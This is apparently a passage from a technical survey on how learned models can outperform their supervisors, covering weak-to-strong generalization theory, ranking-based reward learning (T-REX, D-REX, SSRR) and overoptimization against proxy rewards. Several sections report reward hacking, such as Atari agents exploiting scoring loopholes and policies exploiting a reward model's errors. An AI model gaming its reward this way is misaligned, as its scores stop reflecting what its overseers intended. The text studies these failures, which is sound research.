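Real students can rarely represent the truth exactly. Charikar and colleagues extend the theorem to a student whose best possible error is $\varepsilon$ and which is trained on a limited number of weak labels. This adds terms to the bound, one of them proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, as large as the misfit in the example, so the guarantee can disappear even when the student is good.

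In Charikar and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, the student's gain over its teacher nearly equaled the misfit. The match was less close on real molecules, where they trained eight students, each on the labels of a different weak model, to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The simple inequality failed in all eight cases, because each student's error exceeded its teacher's error minus the misfit. The excess ranged from 0.04 to 0.17, on student errors between about 1.07 and 1.24. However, the student with the smallest predicted error was also the most accurate.

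Misfit can also measure a loss. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the teacher and student, the student was worse than its teacher by about as much as the two disagreed. The same happened when both models had little pretraining data. In that case, the eight-layer "strong" network had learned a worse representation than the two-layer "weak" one, so size alone doesn't determine which model should teach.

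*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the exact gain over the teacher for students that project the teacher onto a flat class. The gain is the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent, minus the part of the truth that it cannot represent. Suppose the student can only fit straight lines. It removes 0.10 of error by dropping a wiggle the teacher got wrong, but adds 0.04 because it cannot follow a bend in the true curve, so the gain is 0.06. If the bend adds 0.15 instead, the student is worse than its teacher by 0.05.

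Li and Cai also prove that a developer cannot always tell from unlabelled data whether the student has improved on the teacher. In one of their constructions, teacher and student disagree by 1, and two different truths fit everything a developer can observe without correct labels. The student is worse than the teacher under one truth, with an error of 4.25 against 3.25, and better under the other, with 8.25 against 11.25. A developer therefore needs some correct labels, or a justified assumption about the truth, before treating disagreement as improvement.

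### From numbers to probabilities

Squared error doesn't suit tasks where the answer is a category. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) to Bregman divergences, a family of distance measures that includes both squared error and KL divergence. With KL divergence, the inequality becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,s)\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,g)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,g),$$

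provided the student minimises the reverse KL to its teacher within a convex class that contains the truth.

The running example satisfies these conditions with one change. The teacher gives answers A, B and C probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A is correct. Suppose the student's class contains only distributions that rule out C. The closest of these to the teacher under reverse KL gives A probability two thirds and B one third. The student's divergence from the truth is 0.405 and the teacher's is 0.511. The difference of 0.105 exactly equals the misfit. Although the reward measured only resemblance to the teacher, the student scores 0.67 and the teacher 0.6, because the student's class already excludes the wrong answer C.

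Ordinary training on weak labels minimises forward KL, which is infinite for this student because the teacher sometimes answers C and the student gives C zero probability. Real classifiers also violate the convexity condition, because a network generally cannot reproduce the average of two other networks' probabilities.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor the assumption that the student's class contains the truth. Their result concerns errors averaged over the randomness of training. A teacher trained on a different sample would have made somewhat different mistakes, and many possible teachers could have produced much the same student. If the student's predictions equal the average of those teachers' predictions, its expected squared error is the teacher's minus the expected misfit. Any departure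 from that average adds an error term, which can cancel the gain.

In this account, the student does better by approximating the average of teachers trained on different samples, which removes mistakes that depend on one teacher's sample but keeps those that every such teacher would make. For one form of linear regression, Xu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large student approaches this average. In their experiments with classifiers, students improved consistently when the loss also included reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and teacher and is less sensitive to uncertain labels.

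### Stopping before the mistakes

These theorems describe a fully trained student, but the advantage can also come from when training stops. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The teacher has a limited number of neurons but is otherwise as good as possible, while the student is infinitely wide. The student's predictions start at zero and move toward the teacher's at a different speed for each pattern. By time $t$, the student has copied a fraction $1-e^{-\psi t}$ of a pattern with speed $\psi$.

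Suppose the truth has speed 1 and squared size 1, and the teacher reproduces it exactly but adds errors with speed 0.01 and squared size 0.10. At time 5, the student has copied 99.3% of the truth and 4.9% of the errors, so its squared error is about 0.0003. At time 500, it has also copied 99.3% of the errors, and its squared error is 0.099, close to the teacher's 0.10.

Oliveira and Paquette show that, with the truth scaled to size 1, the student's error can never fall below the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's is 0.0001 at best. When all the patterns in the truth have the same degree of complexity, the student can reach an error of that order if training stops at the right time. When the patterns have several degrees of complexity, each degree can require a different stopping time, which makes the gain smaller. Without early stopping, the student reproduces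 the teacher. These results rest on an approximation for large networks that closely matches their simulations.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect in linear regression with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on one small batch at a time. The teacher's training leaves random noise in its parameters, and the student filters some of it out because it learns different patterns at different speeds. This applies to students with the same design as their teachers, so it may also help explain the born-again networks in the previous section.

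### Learning features that the teacher lacks

The student's features are fixed in the models above, but in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) the student learns its own. The paper uses artificial images that contain easy signals, hard signals and noise. A hard signal can appear in positive or negative form, and both forms have the same label. The weak teacher is linear, so its responses to the two forms cancel, and it is right half the time on images with only hard signals. The student has a nonlinear layer that can detect either form.

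The student learns the hard signals from images that contain both easy and hard ones. The teacher labels those images correctly because of the easy signal, and the student learns that the hard signal goes with the same label. Suppose 40% of images have only easy signals, 40% have both and 20% have only hard ones. If the teacher is right on every image with an easy signal and on half of the rest, its accuracy is 90%, and a student that learns both signals can reach 100%. If too few images have both signals, the student has no reliable labels from which to learn the hard ones.

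The amount of data determines how the gain arises. When data are scarce, the student fits every label, including the wrong ones, by memorising the noise in individual images. It still does well on new images, but only if it has enough examples to learn the signals. When data are abundant, the student becomes nearly perfect early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the wrong labels. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, the student's error rose back to about the teacher's level when training continued until it fitted every label.

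### A student no stronger than its teacher

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can outperform its teacher without any advantage in capacity, features or stopping time. In their model, both are the same kind of linear regression, trained to completion by the same rule. They differ only in their training data. The teacher learns from correct but noisy labels, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on $m$ new inputs.

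When the number of labels $m$ is smaller than the number of parameters, the inputs don't determine the student completely. It recovers only the part of the teacher's solution that affects predictions on those inputs, and sets the rest to zero. As $m$ grows, the student recovers more of the truth but also more of the teacher's noise, and it outperforms the teacher when it has enough of the truth and little enough of the noise. The values of $m$ where this happens depend on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, and sometimes form two separate intervals. Once $m$ reaches the number of parameters, the student copies the teacher exactly.

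Zeinalpour and Najafi find that results vary more when the student has more features than the teacher. In some conditions, extra labels still eliminate the gain. In others, more labels help, but only if the student exceeds a minimum width. They also cite a large study of distillation in language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

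### When the student copies or shares the errors

The gain disappears in all of these models if the student fits the teacher's errors completely. Burns and colleagues predict the same for their own method. With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should imitate the teacher perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Their students moved in that direction when they were much larger than their teachers, and accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language benchmarks, the PGR would have been 15 points higher if training had stopped at the best moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and also warns against too much training on weak labels.

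If a student agrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is right, that is a sign the student has copied errors. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the student repeats 95% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. The student is then right 78.5% of the time and agrees with the teacher 84.5% of the time, whereas a perfect student would agree only 70% of the time. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the teacher's accuracy in every task with plain training. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, even though they had more capacity to fit them, and the confidence loss reduced copying further.

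A student can also easily learn its teacher's errors. In an example from Li and Cai, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 when it can't represent the largest mistake and 6 when it can. A teacher's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how good a supervisor it is for a particular student. Shared errors are a practical concern for language models because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer.

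### Did the student already know the task?

One objection to these experiments is that the strong model had already gained the ability in pretraining, and the weak labels only indicated which task to perform. Burns and colleagues largely accept this. They say they aim to elicit what the strong model already knows, and they warn that its pretraining data probably included questions similar to those in the benchmarks.

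Some of their results support the objection. On many of the seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as with full fine-tuning. For the largest students, prompting with five examples labelled by a weak model also worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Wen and colleagues' results also support the objection, because one of their methods failed where the student's untrained predictions were poor. They attribute the negligible gain for Claude Sonnet 4 to the weak preferences they obtained from the untrained model.

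But the student does not need to have seen the task before. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label images for models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students had never seen the categories during pretraining, yet they classified images much more accurately than AlexNet. Their good visual features made the correct categories easier to learn than AlexNet's mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette, Oh and colleagues, and Zeinalpour and Najafi model students with no pretraining.

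Weak labels can also change what the student represents. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the internal activity of strong models. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the strong model was fine-tuned and 78% after it was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. The weak labels therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the student's internal activity, in addition to indicating which question to answer.

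The objection is strongest as a criticism of the PGR, which compares the student with its teacher rather than with its own performance before training. The chess models had seen many games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. After training on labels from much weaker teachers, students sometimes solved fewer puzzles than before. A student can therefore outperform its teacher even if training on the teacher's labels made it worse.

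## What can rankings of demonstrations teach that copying them cannot?

A ranking of demonstrations shows which differences between them are improvements, which the demonstrations alone do not. A learner can infer a reward from the ranking and then search for behaviour that scores higher on it than any demonstration. Learners trained this way on video games and simulated robots have often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. In some games they have failed completely, because different rewards can fit the same ranking but give different scores to behaviour outside the demonstrations.

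Some of the gain from a ranking comes from repeating the best demonstrated behaviour more often. In the running example, the target gives the correct answer, A, with probability 0.6. A ranking with A at the top is enough for the learner to answer A every time, which raises its score from 0.6 to 1.0. The learner then beats the average demonstration but only equals the best one. To beat the best one, it has to extrapolate to behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

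### Knowing which features are good

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver, without knowing how to score what it sees. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and collisions, with unknown weights $w_i$. A policy's expected score is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(\pi),\qquad \mu_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_i(s_t)\Big].$$

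Here $\phi_i(s_t)$ is the value of feature $i$ in the state at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy whose feature totals $\mu_i$ match the expert's. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, then

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{expert}})|\;\le\;\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_{\text{expert}})\|_2,$$

so a close match in feature totals guarantees a close match in score. The algorithm guesses a reward in each round, but the guarantee holds even if it never finds the expert's true reward.

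The bound limits the learner in both directions, as Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out. A learner that matches a bad expert will be almost as bad. They remove the upper limit by assuming that the developer knows whether each feature is good or bad. After flipping the bad ones, every weight is at least zero, and the weights add up to 1. The learner then chooses the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights:

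$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_w\sum_i w_i\big[\mu_i(\pi)-\mu_i(\pi_{\text{expert}})\big].$$

This value is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem it stays the same if the weights are chosen before the policy, and for any fixed weights the best policy does at least as well as the expert. Apart from errors that shrink with more data and computation, the learner scores at least $J(\pi_{\text{expert}})+v^*$, with no upper limit.

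For example, suppose the expert's totals are 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and another policy has 0.7 and 0.8. If both features are good, the second policy is better by at least 0.1 whatever the weights. If the developer doesn't know whether speed is good, its weight could be −1, and the second policy could be worse by 0.1. Syed and Schapire note that including every feature and its negative forces $v^*$ to zero, so the learner goes back to copying.

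In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced the expert's 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed, avoided collisions and stayed on the road. It achieved the same results without an expert, so the improvement here came entirely from knowing which features were good.

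### From a ranking to a reward

Developers can't easily list good and bad features when the learner sees only the pixels of a screen. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead infer a reward from a ranking. Their method, T-REX, starts with trajectories, which are the sequences of states in recorded runs, ordered from worst to best. A neural network gives each state $s$ a reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$, and the sum over a trajectory $\tau$ is its predicted total, $G(\tau)$. To estimate the probability that $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$, T-REX applies the logistic function $\sigma$ to the difference between their totals:

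$$P=\sigma\big(G(\tau_j)-G(\tau_i)\big).$$

The loss is $-\log P$, summed over pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks higher. If the predicted totals are 2 for the worse run and 3 for the better one, $P$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Raising the better run's total to 5 lowers the loss to 0.05. Once the network has learned to rank the runs correctly, T-REX freezes it and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high predicted total.

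This reward does not measure resemblance to a demonstration. In the human rankings used to train POLAR, by contrast, the reference was always the best answer. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. A reward of zero everywhere meets that requirement, but ranking even one run above another rules it out, because the two runs must then receive different rewards.

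Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they took 12 runs from an agent at different stages of training and ranked them by their true scores. Twelve runs give only 66 pairs, so for seven of the games they took 6,000 pairs of short snippets from the runs, ranking each snippet by the run it came from. In each pair, the snippet from the better run began no earlier in the game than the other, which encouraged a reward that rises with progress. They also hid the score and the number of lives left so that the network couldn't read them off the screen.

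In a repeat of the experiment, the rankings came from crowd workers, who watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance. In the table, accuracy is the share of these choices that agreed with the true scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX, true ranking | Crowd accuracy | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 356 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 0.3 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
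| Enduro | 84 | 0.3 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 0 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 370 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. Direct copying scored below the average demonstration in every game. These figures slightly overstate T-REX's performance because they come from the best of three training runs. The demonstrations were also weak, so there was a lot of room to improve on them.

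T-REX had mixed results when trained on recordings of novice human players. It scored 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best novice scored 4,210, and it also beat the novices in Q*bert and Space Invaders. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and less than half the best novice's score in Ms Pacman. Brown and colleagues note that these two games, like Hero, combine navigating a maze with several competing objectives.

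### Does the learned reward extrapolate?

A high score doesn't prove that the network has inferred the demonstrator's goal, so Brown and colleagues compared the total reward it predicted with the true score on additional runs, including some much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less well in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

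In Q*bert, the policy scored very well even though the learned reward was poor. It had found a way to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. This score is therefore weak evidence for extrapolation.

In simulated walking tasks, the policies often improved on the demonstrated style of movement instead of finding a new one. In the weakest set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, the robot crawled a distance of 12.5 at best. The T-REX policy learned a similar crawl but travelled 46.9. With better demonstrations, the best of which reached 89.9, it travelled 143.4, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 199.1. The learned reward was less accurate for Ant, a four-legged robot, and the T-REX policy travelled only 7.3, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration.

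A ranking doesn't always require a judge. When Brown and colleagues ordered the robot demonstrations by when the training agent produced them, T-REX did about as well on most tasks. This worked because the agent was improving, so later runs were usually better.

### Making a ranking with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, build a ranking from unranked demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs this clone at several noise levels $\eta$, where the clone takes a random action with probability $\eta$ and its own choice otherwise. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more and passes the ranking to T-REX.

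The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that more noise makes the clone worse. Suppose each state has one correct action among many, and the clone picks it with probability $\beta$. The noisy clone is then wrong with probability of about

$$1-\beta(1-\eta).$$

With $\beta=0.6$, the error rate rises from 40% without noise to 70% at $\eta=0.5$ and 100% at $\eta=1$. This calculation treats mistakes as equally likely in every state, and it gives an error rate rather than a performance score. In Brown and colleagues' tests, though, average performance also fell almost steadily as noise increased.

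D-REX thus gets its information about quality from the assumption that the demonstrator beats a random policy. The clone ranks above the random policy, and the next section applies this idea of a two-policy ranking to language models.

D-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 95 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 59, and 973 in HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 188. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

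These results depend a lot on the choice of task. Brown and colleagues trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step it survived, regardless of the demonstrations. That agent beat the best demonstration in three of seven Atari games, though D-REX did better in all three. For the Atari games, they also gave D-REX four runs in which the player did nothing, and ranked them last. Without these runs, the agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. Ranking inactivity last is a sensible assumption for most games, but it adds information about the task.

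GAIL, which uses no ranking, also beat the best demonstration on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It scored 2,700, while the best demonstration scored 1,168 and D-REX scored 2,072. This may be because GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative. If a fall ends the run, staying upright earns more reward even when the behaviour doesn't closely resemble the demonstrations.

### How much worse does noise make a policy?

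D-REX's ranking keeps the order of the noise levels but discards the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this implies for three runs with predicted totals $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, from least to most noisy. With $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed, the slope of the pairwise loss is zero when

$$\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\sigma(r_2-r_3)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}.$$

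The middle run gets the average of the other two, whether its noise level was 50% or 1%.

In ten games and robot tasks, Chen and colleagues found that performance usually followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and that the curve's shape depended on the task. A fitted curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without using the true reward. Adversarial imitation supplies an initial policy and a rough reward. SSRR adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward so that each run's total reward matches the curve at that run's noise level.

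In the table, correlation means agreement between learned and true totals, averaged over five attempts.

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX policy | SSRR policy | D-REX correlation | SSRR correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of the five learned rewards correlated best with the true one. A developer who didn't know the true reward couldn't make that choice, so the methods would score lower in practice.

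A real robot arm also learned to hit topspin shots in table tennis from five human-guided demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones and had more spin. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 20% when trained with plain adversarial imitation.

Later papers describe problems with using noise to degrade a policy. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that a random action may do great harm in one state and none in another. Noise also produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. They degrade the policy systematically instead, and obtain rewards that match the true ones at least as well. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks, and that a frozen reward becomes unreliable when the new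 policy reaches states absent from the demonstrations.

### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove that a learner with a sufficiently accurate reward must outperform a sufficiently poor demonstrator. Let $R^*(s)$ be the true reward in state $s$ and $\hat R(s)=\sum_i w_i\phi_i(s)$ the learned one, with the sizes of the weights adding up to at most 1. The error is $\varepsilon(s)=R^*(s)-\hat R(s)$, and $\|\varepsilon\|_\infty$ is its largest size in any state. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy, $J(\pi)$ a policy's expected true reward with discount $\gamma$, and $J(\mathcal D)$ the average true reward of the demonstrations. As before, $\mu(\pi)$ contains a policy's feature totals, and $\|\mu(\pi^*)-\mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any of them. The learned policy beats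 the demonstrator if

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)\;>\;\|\mu(\pi^*)-\mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty+\frac{2\|\varepsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Writing the true reward as the learned reward plus the error gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_i w_i\big[\mu_i(\pi^*)-\mu_i(\hat\pi)\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\varepsilon(s_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\varepsilon(s_t)\Big].$$

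The first sum is at most the largest difference in feature totals, because the weights are limited. Each of the other two terms is at most $\|\varepsilon\|_\infty(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\|\varepsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. The learned policy's shortfall is therefore at most the right-hand side of the condition, so the learned policy is better than the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than that.

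If reinforcement learning finds the best policy for $\hat R$, the first sum can't be positive, and only the error term remains. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so a run is worth at most 100. If the learned reward is off by at most 0.05 in every state, the error term is 10, and the learner beats any demonstrator more than 10 points below the best policy. If the error can be as large as 0.5, the error term is 100 and the condition can never hold.

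A ranking helps meet the condition only by making $\varepsilon$ small, and $\varepsilon$ has to be small even in states that the demonstrations never reached.

### Two rewards that fit the same ranking

Suppose a judge ranks three answers to a question. The one with three paragraphs is best, the one with two is next, and the one with a single paragraph is worst. Both of these rewards fit the ranking, where $n$ is the number of paragraphs:

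| Paragraphs | $R_1=n$ | $R_2=8n-n^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst demonstration) | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 (best demonstration) | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

If answers can have up to eight paragraphs, a learner that infers $R_1$ will always write eight. If $R_2$ is the true reward, those answers earn a reward of 0, less than the worst demonstration. A learner that infers $R_2$ when $R_1$ is true writes four paragraphs and still beats the best demonstration. The pairwise loss can't be used to tell which reward is right, because multiplying either by a large enough number brings its loss as close to zero as desired.

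More comparisons help only if they include behaviour that the candidate rewards rank differently. Brown and colleagues prove that ranking all possible policies never leaves more candidate rewards than identifying only the best policy. They also show, under simplifying assumptions, that each random comparison halves the number of wrong candidates, so seven comparisons eliminate more than 99% of them. But comparisons among demonstrations aren't random. If every ranked answer had one to three paragraphs, both $R_1$ and $R_2$ would remain candidates, however many rankings we collected.

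This problem occurs in practice. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. Agents could confuse running right with getting the coin, because both goals fitted everything they had seen. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), learned rewards predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly but still produced poor policies. Optimising them drove the policy away from the training data, towards behaviour with a high learned reward but a low true reward. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the state all made this worse.

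*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It studies the whole set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations, given a stated limit on how far the demonstrator is from optimal, rather than choosing one reward.

### What comparisons can guarantee

Theories of learning from comparisons usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. Repeated votes then show how much the two rewards differ, as well as which is higher. Under $R_1$, 73% of judges would prefer two paragraphs to one, and the same share would prefer three to two. Under $R_2$, 99% would prefer two to one and 95% would prefer three to two. With enough votes, a learner that knows the reward is a combination of $n$ and $n^2$ could work out both coefficients, and so the value of eight paragraphs,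 without seeing an answer of that length. If the true reward has some other form, this calculation can be badly wrong.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao published the first guarantees for this kind of training in 2023, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises them. For rewards that are linear in known features, the best-fitting reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate. A policy that maximises the fitted reward can still fail, but one that maximises a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover good behaviour.

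A short argument shows why coverage matters. Suppose the learner's estimate $\hat r(y)$ is within $u(y)$ of the true reward, where $u(y)$ is small for answers about which the comparisons are informative. A pessimistic learner picks the answer $\hat y$ with the highest lower limit, $\hat r(y)-u(y)$. For any good answer $y^*$,

$$r(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-u(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y^*)-u(y^*)\;\ge\;r(y^*)-2u(y^*).$$

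The learner falls short of $y^*$ by at most twice the uncertainty about $y^*$, however little it knows about bad answers. It is guaranteed to improve on the best demonstration only if some answer beats that demonstration by more than twice the uncertainty about that answer. If every comparison involves mediocre answers, the uncertainty about excellent ones may be too large to meet this condition.

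Simple maximisation lacks this protection because it ignores the uncertainty in each estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.6 ± 0.05 for a well-studied answer and 0.8 ± 0.5 for a rarely compared one. A pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds, 0.55 and 0.3, and picks the well-studied answer. An ordinary learner picks the rarely compared answer, whose true value could be as low as 0.3.

### Too much optimisation

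In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a policy is optimized more and more against an imperfect learned reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the data for smaller proxy models. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward at first rose in proportion to $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, but levelled off or fell beyond some value of $K$. The proxy and gold rewards therefore diverged, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, and the gap measures how far the policy exploits the proxy's errors.

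*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the effect as changing smoothly with reward model size and depending only weakly on policy size, though Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences and in those that select the best of several answers. Averaging several reward models can reduce the effect. T-REX averaged five reward networks for its robots but had no anchor to limit how far the policy could move.

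Aouad and colleagues work out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. A judge makes $M$ comparisons, and each answer is relevant to a given question with probability $p$. No policy within a divergence $K$ of its anchor can then improve on it by more than

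$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit the learner's gain because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. Rewards are independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other answer, whose expected reward is still the average. The learner's gain therefore can't exceed that of the best relevant answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. With $p=1$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. The useful divergence grows with $\log M$, so doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to it.

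To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new questions. The highest gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, but $\log M$ explained almost as much (99.0%), while $\sqrt M$ explained only 80.3%. The experiments used a model in place of human judges and selected answers without training a policy on the reward.

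The assumption of independent rewards rules out the kind of extrapolation that T-REX is designed to make. In a game such as Breakout, a screen with five bricks left resembles one with ten, so a network that has learned to assign higher rewards when more bricks are cleared can correctly score a position above any in its data. How much a learner can improve on the best demonstration by using a ranking depends on whether such similarities still hold in states better than those demonstrated.

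## What happens when the reward is scaled to point past the target?

If on-policy distillation gives its reward more weight than its penalty, the optimum moves past the target in the direction from the anchor to the target. Yang and colleagues used this to train students that outscored their teachers by one or two percentage points when each teacher was a further-trained copy of the student. Later experiments reproduced only part of that gain. With larger teachers, students scored higher than with plain distillation but stayed far below the teacher.

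### Moving the optimum

In the form given earlier, on-policy distillation puts equal weight on the reward $\log(\pi_{\text{target}}/\pi_{\text{anchor}})$ and the KL penalty for distance from the anchor. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}).$$

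This is reward maximisation with an anchor and $\beta=1/\lambda$, so the closed-form optimum becomes

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. As *GFD-OPD* (2026) points out, the new objective is plain distillation with $\pi_\lambda$ in the teacher's place. In logarithms, the new target is

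$$\log\pi_\lambda=\log\pi_{\text{target}}+(\lambda-1)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}}-\log Z_\lambda.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the optimum is the target and doesn't depend on the anchor. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the optimum lies between the anchor and the target, and when $\lambda$ is above 1, it lies beyond the target. If the anchor is the teacher before its last round of training, the added term is a multiple of the policy shift. Yang and colleagues call the general method G-OPD and the version with $\lambda$ above 1 ExOPD.

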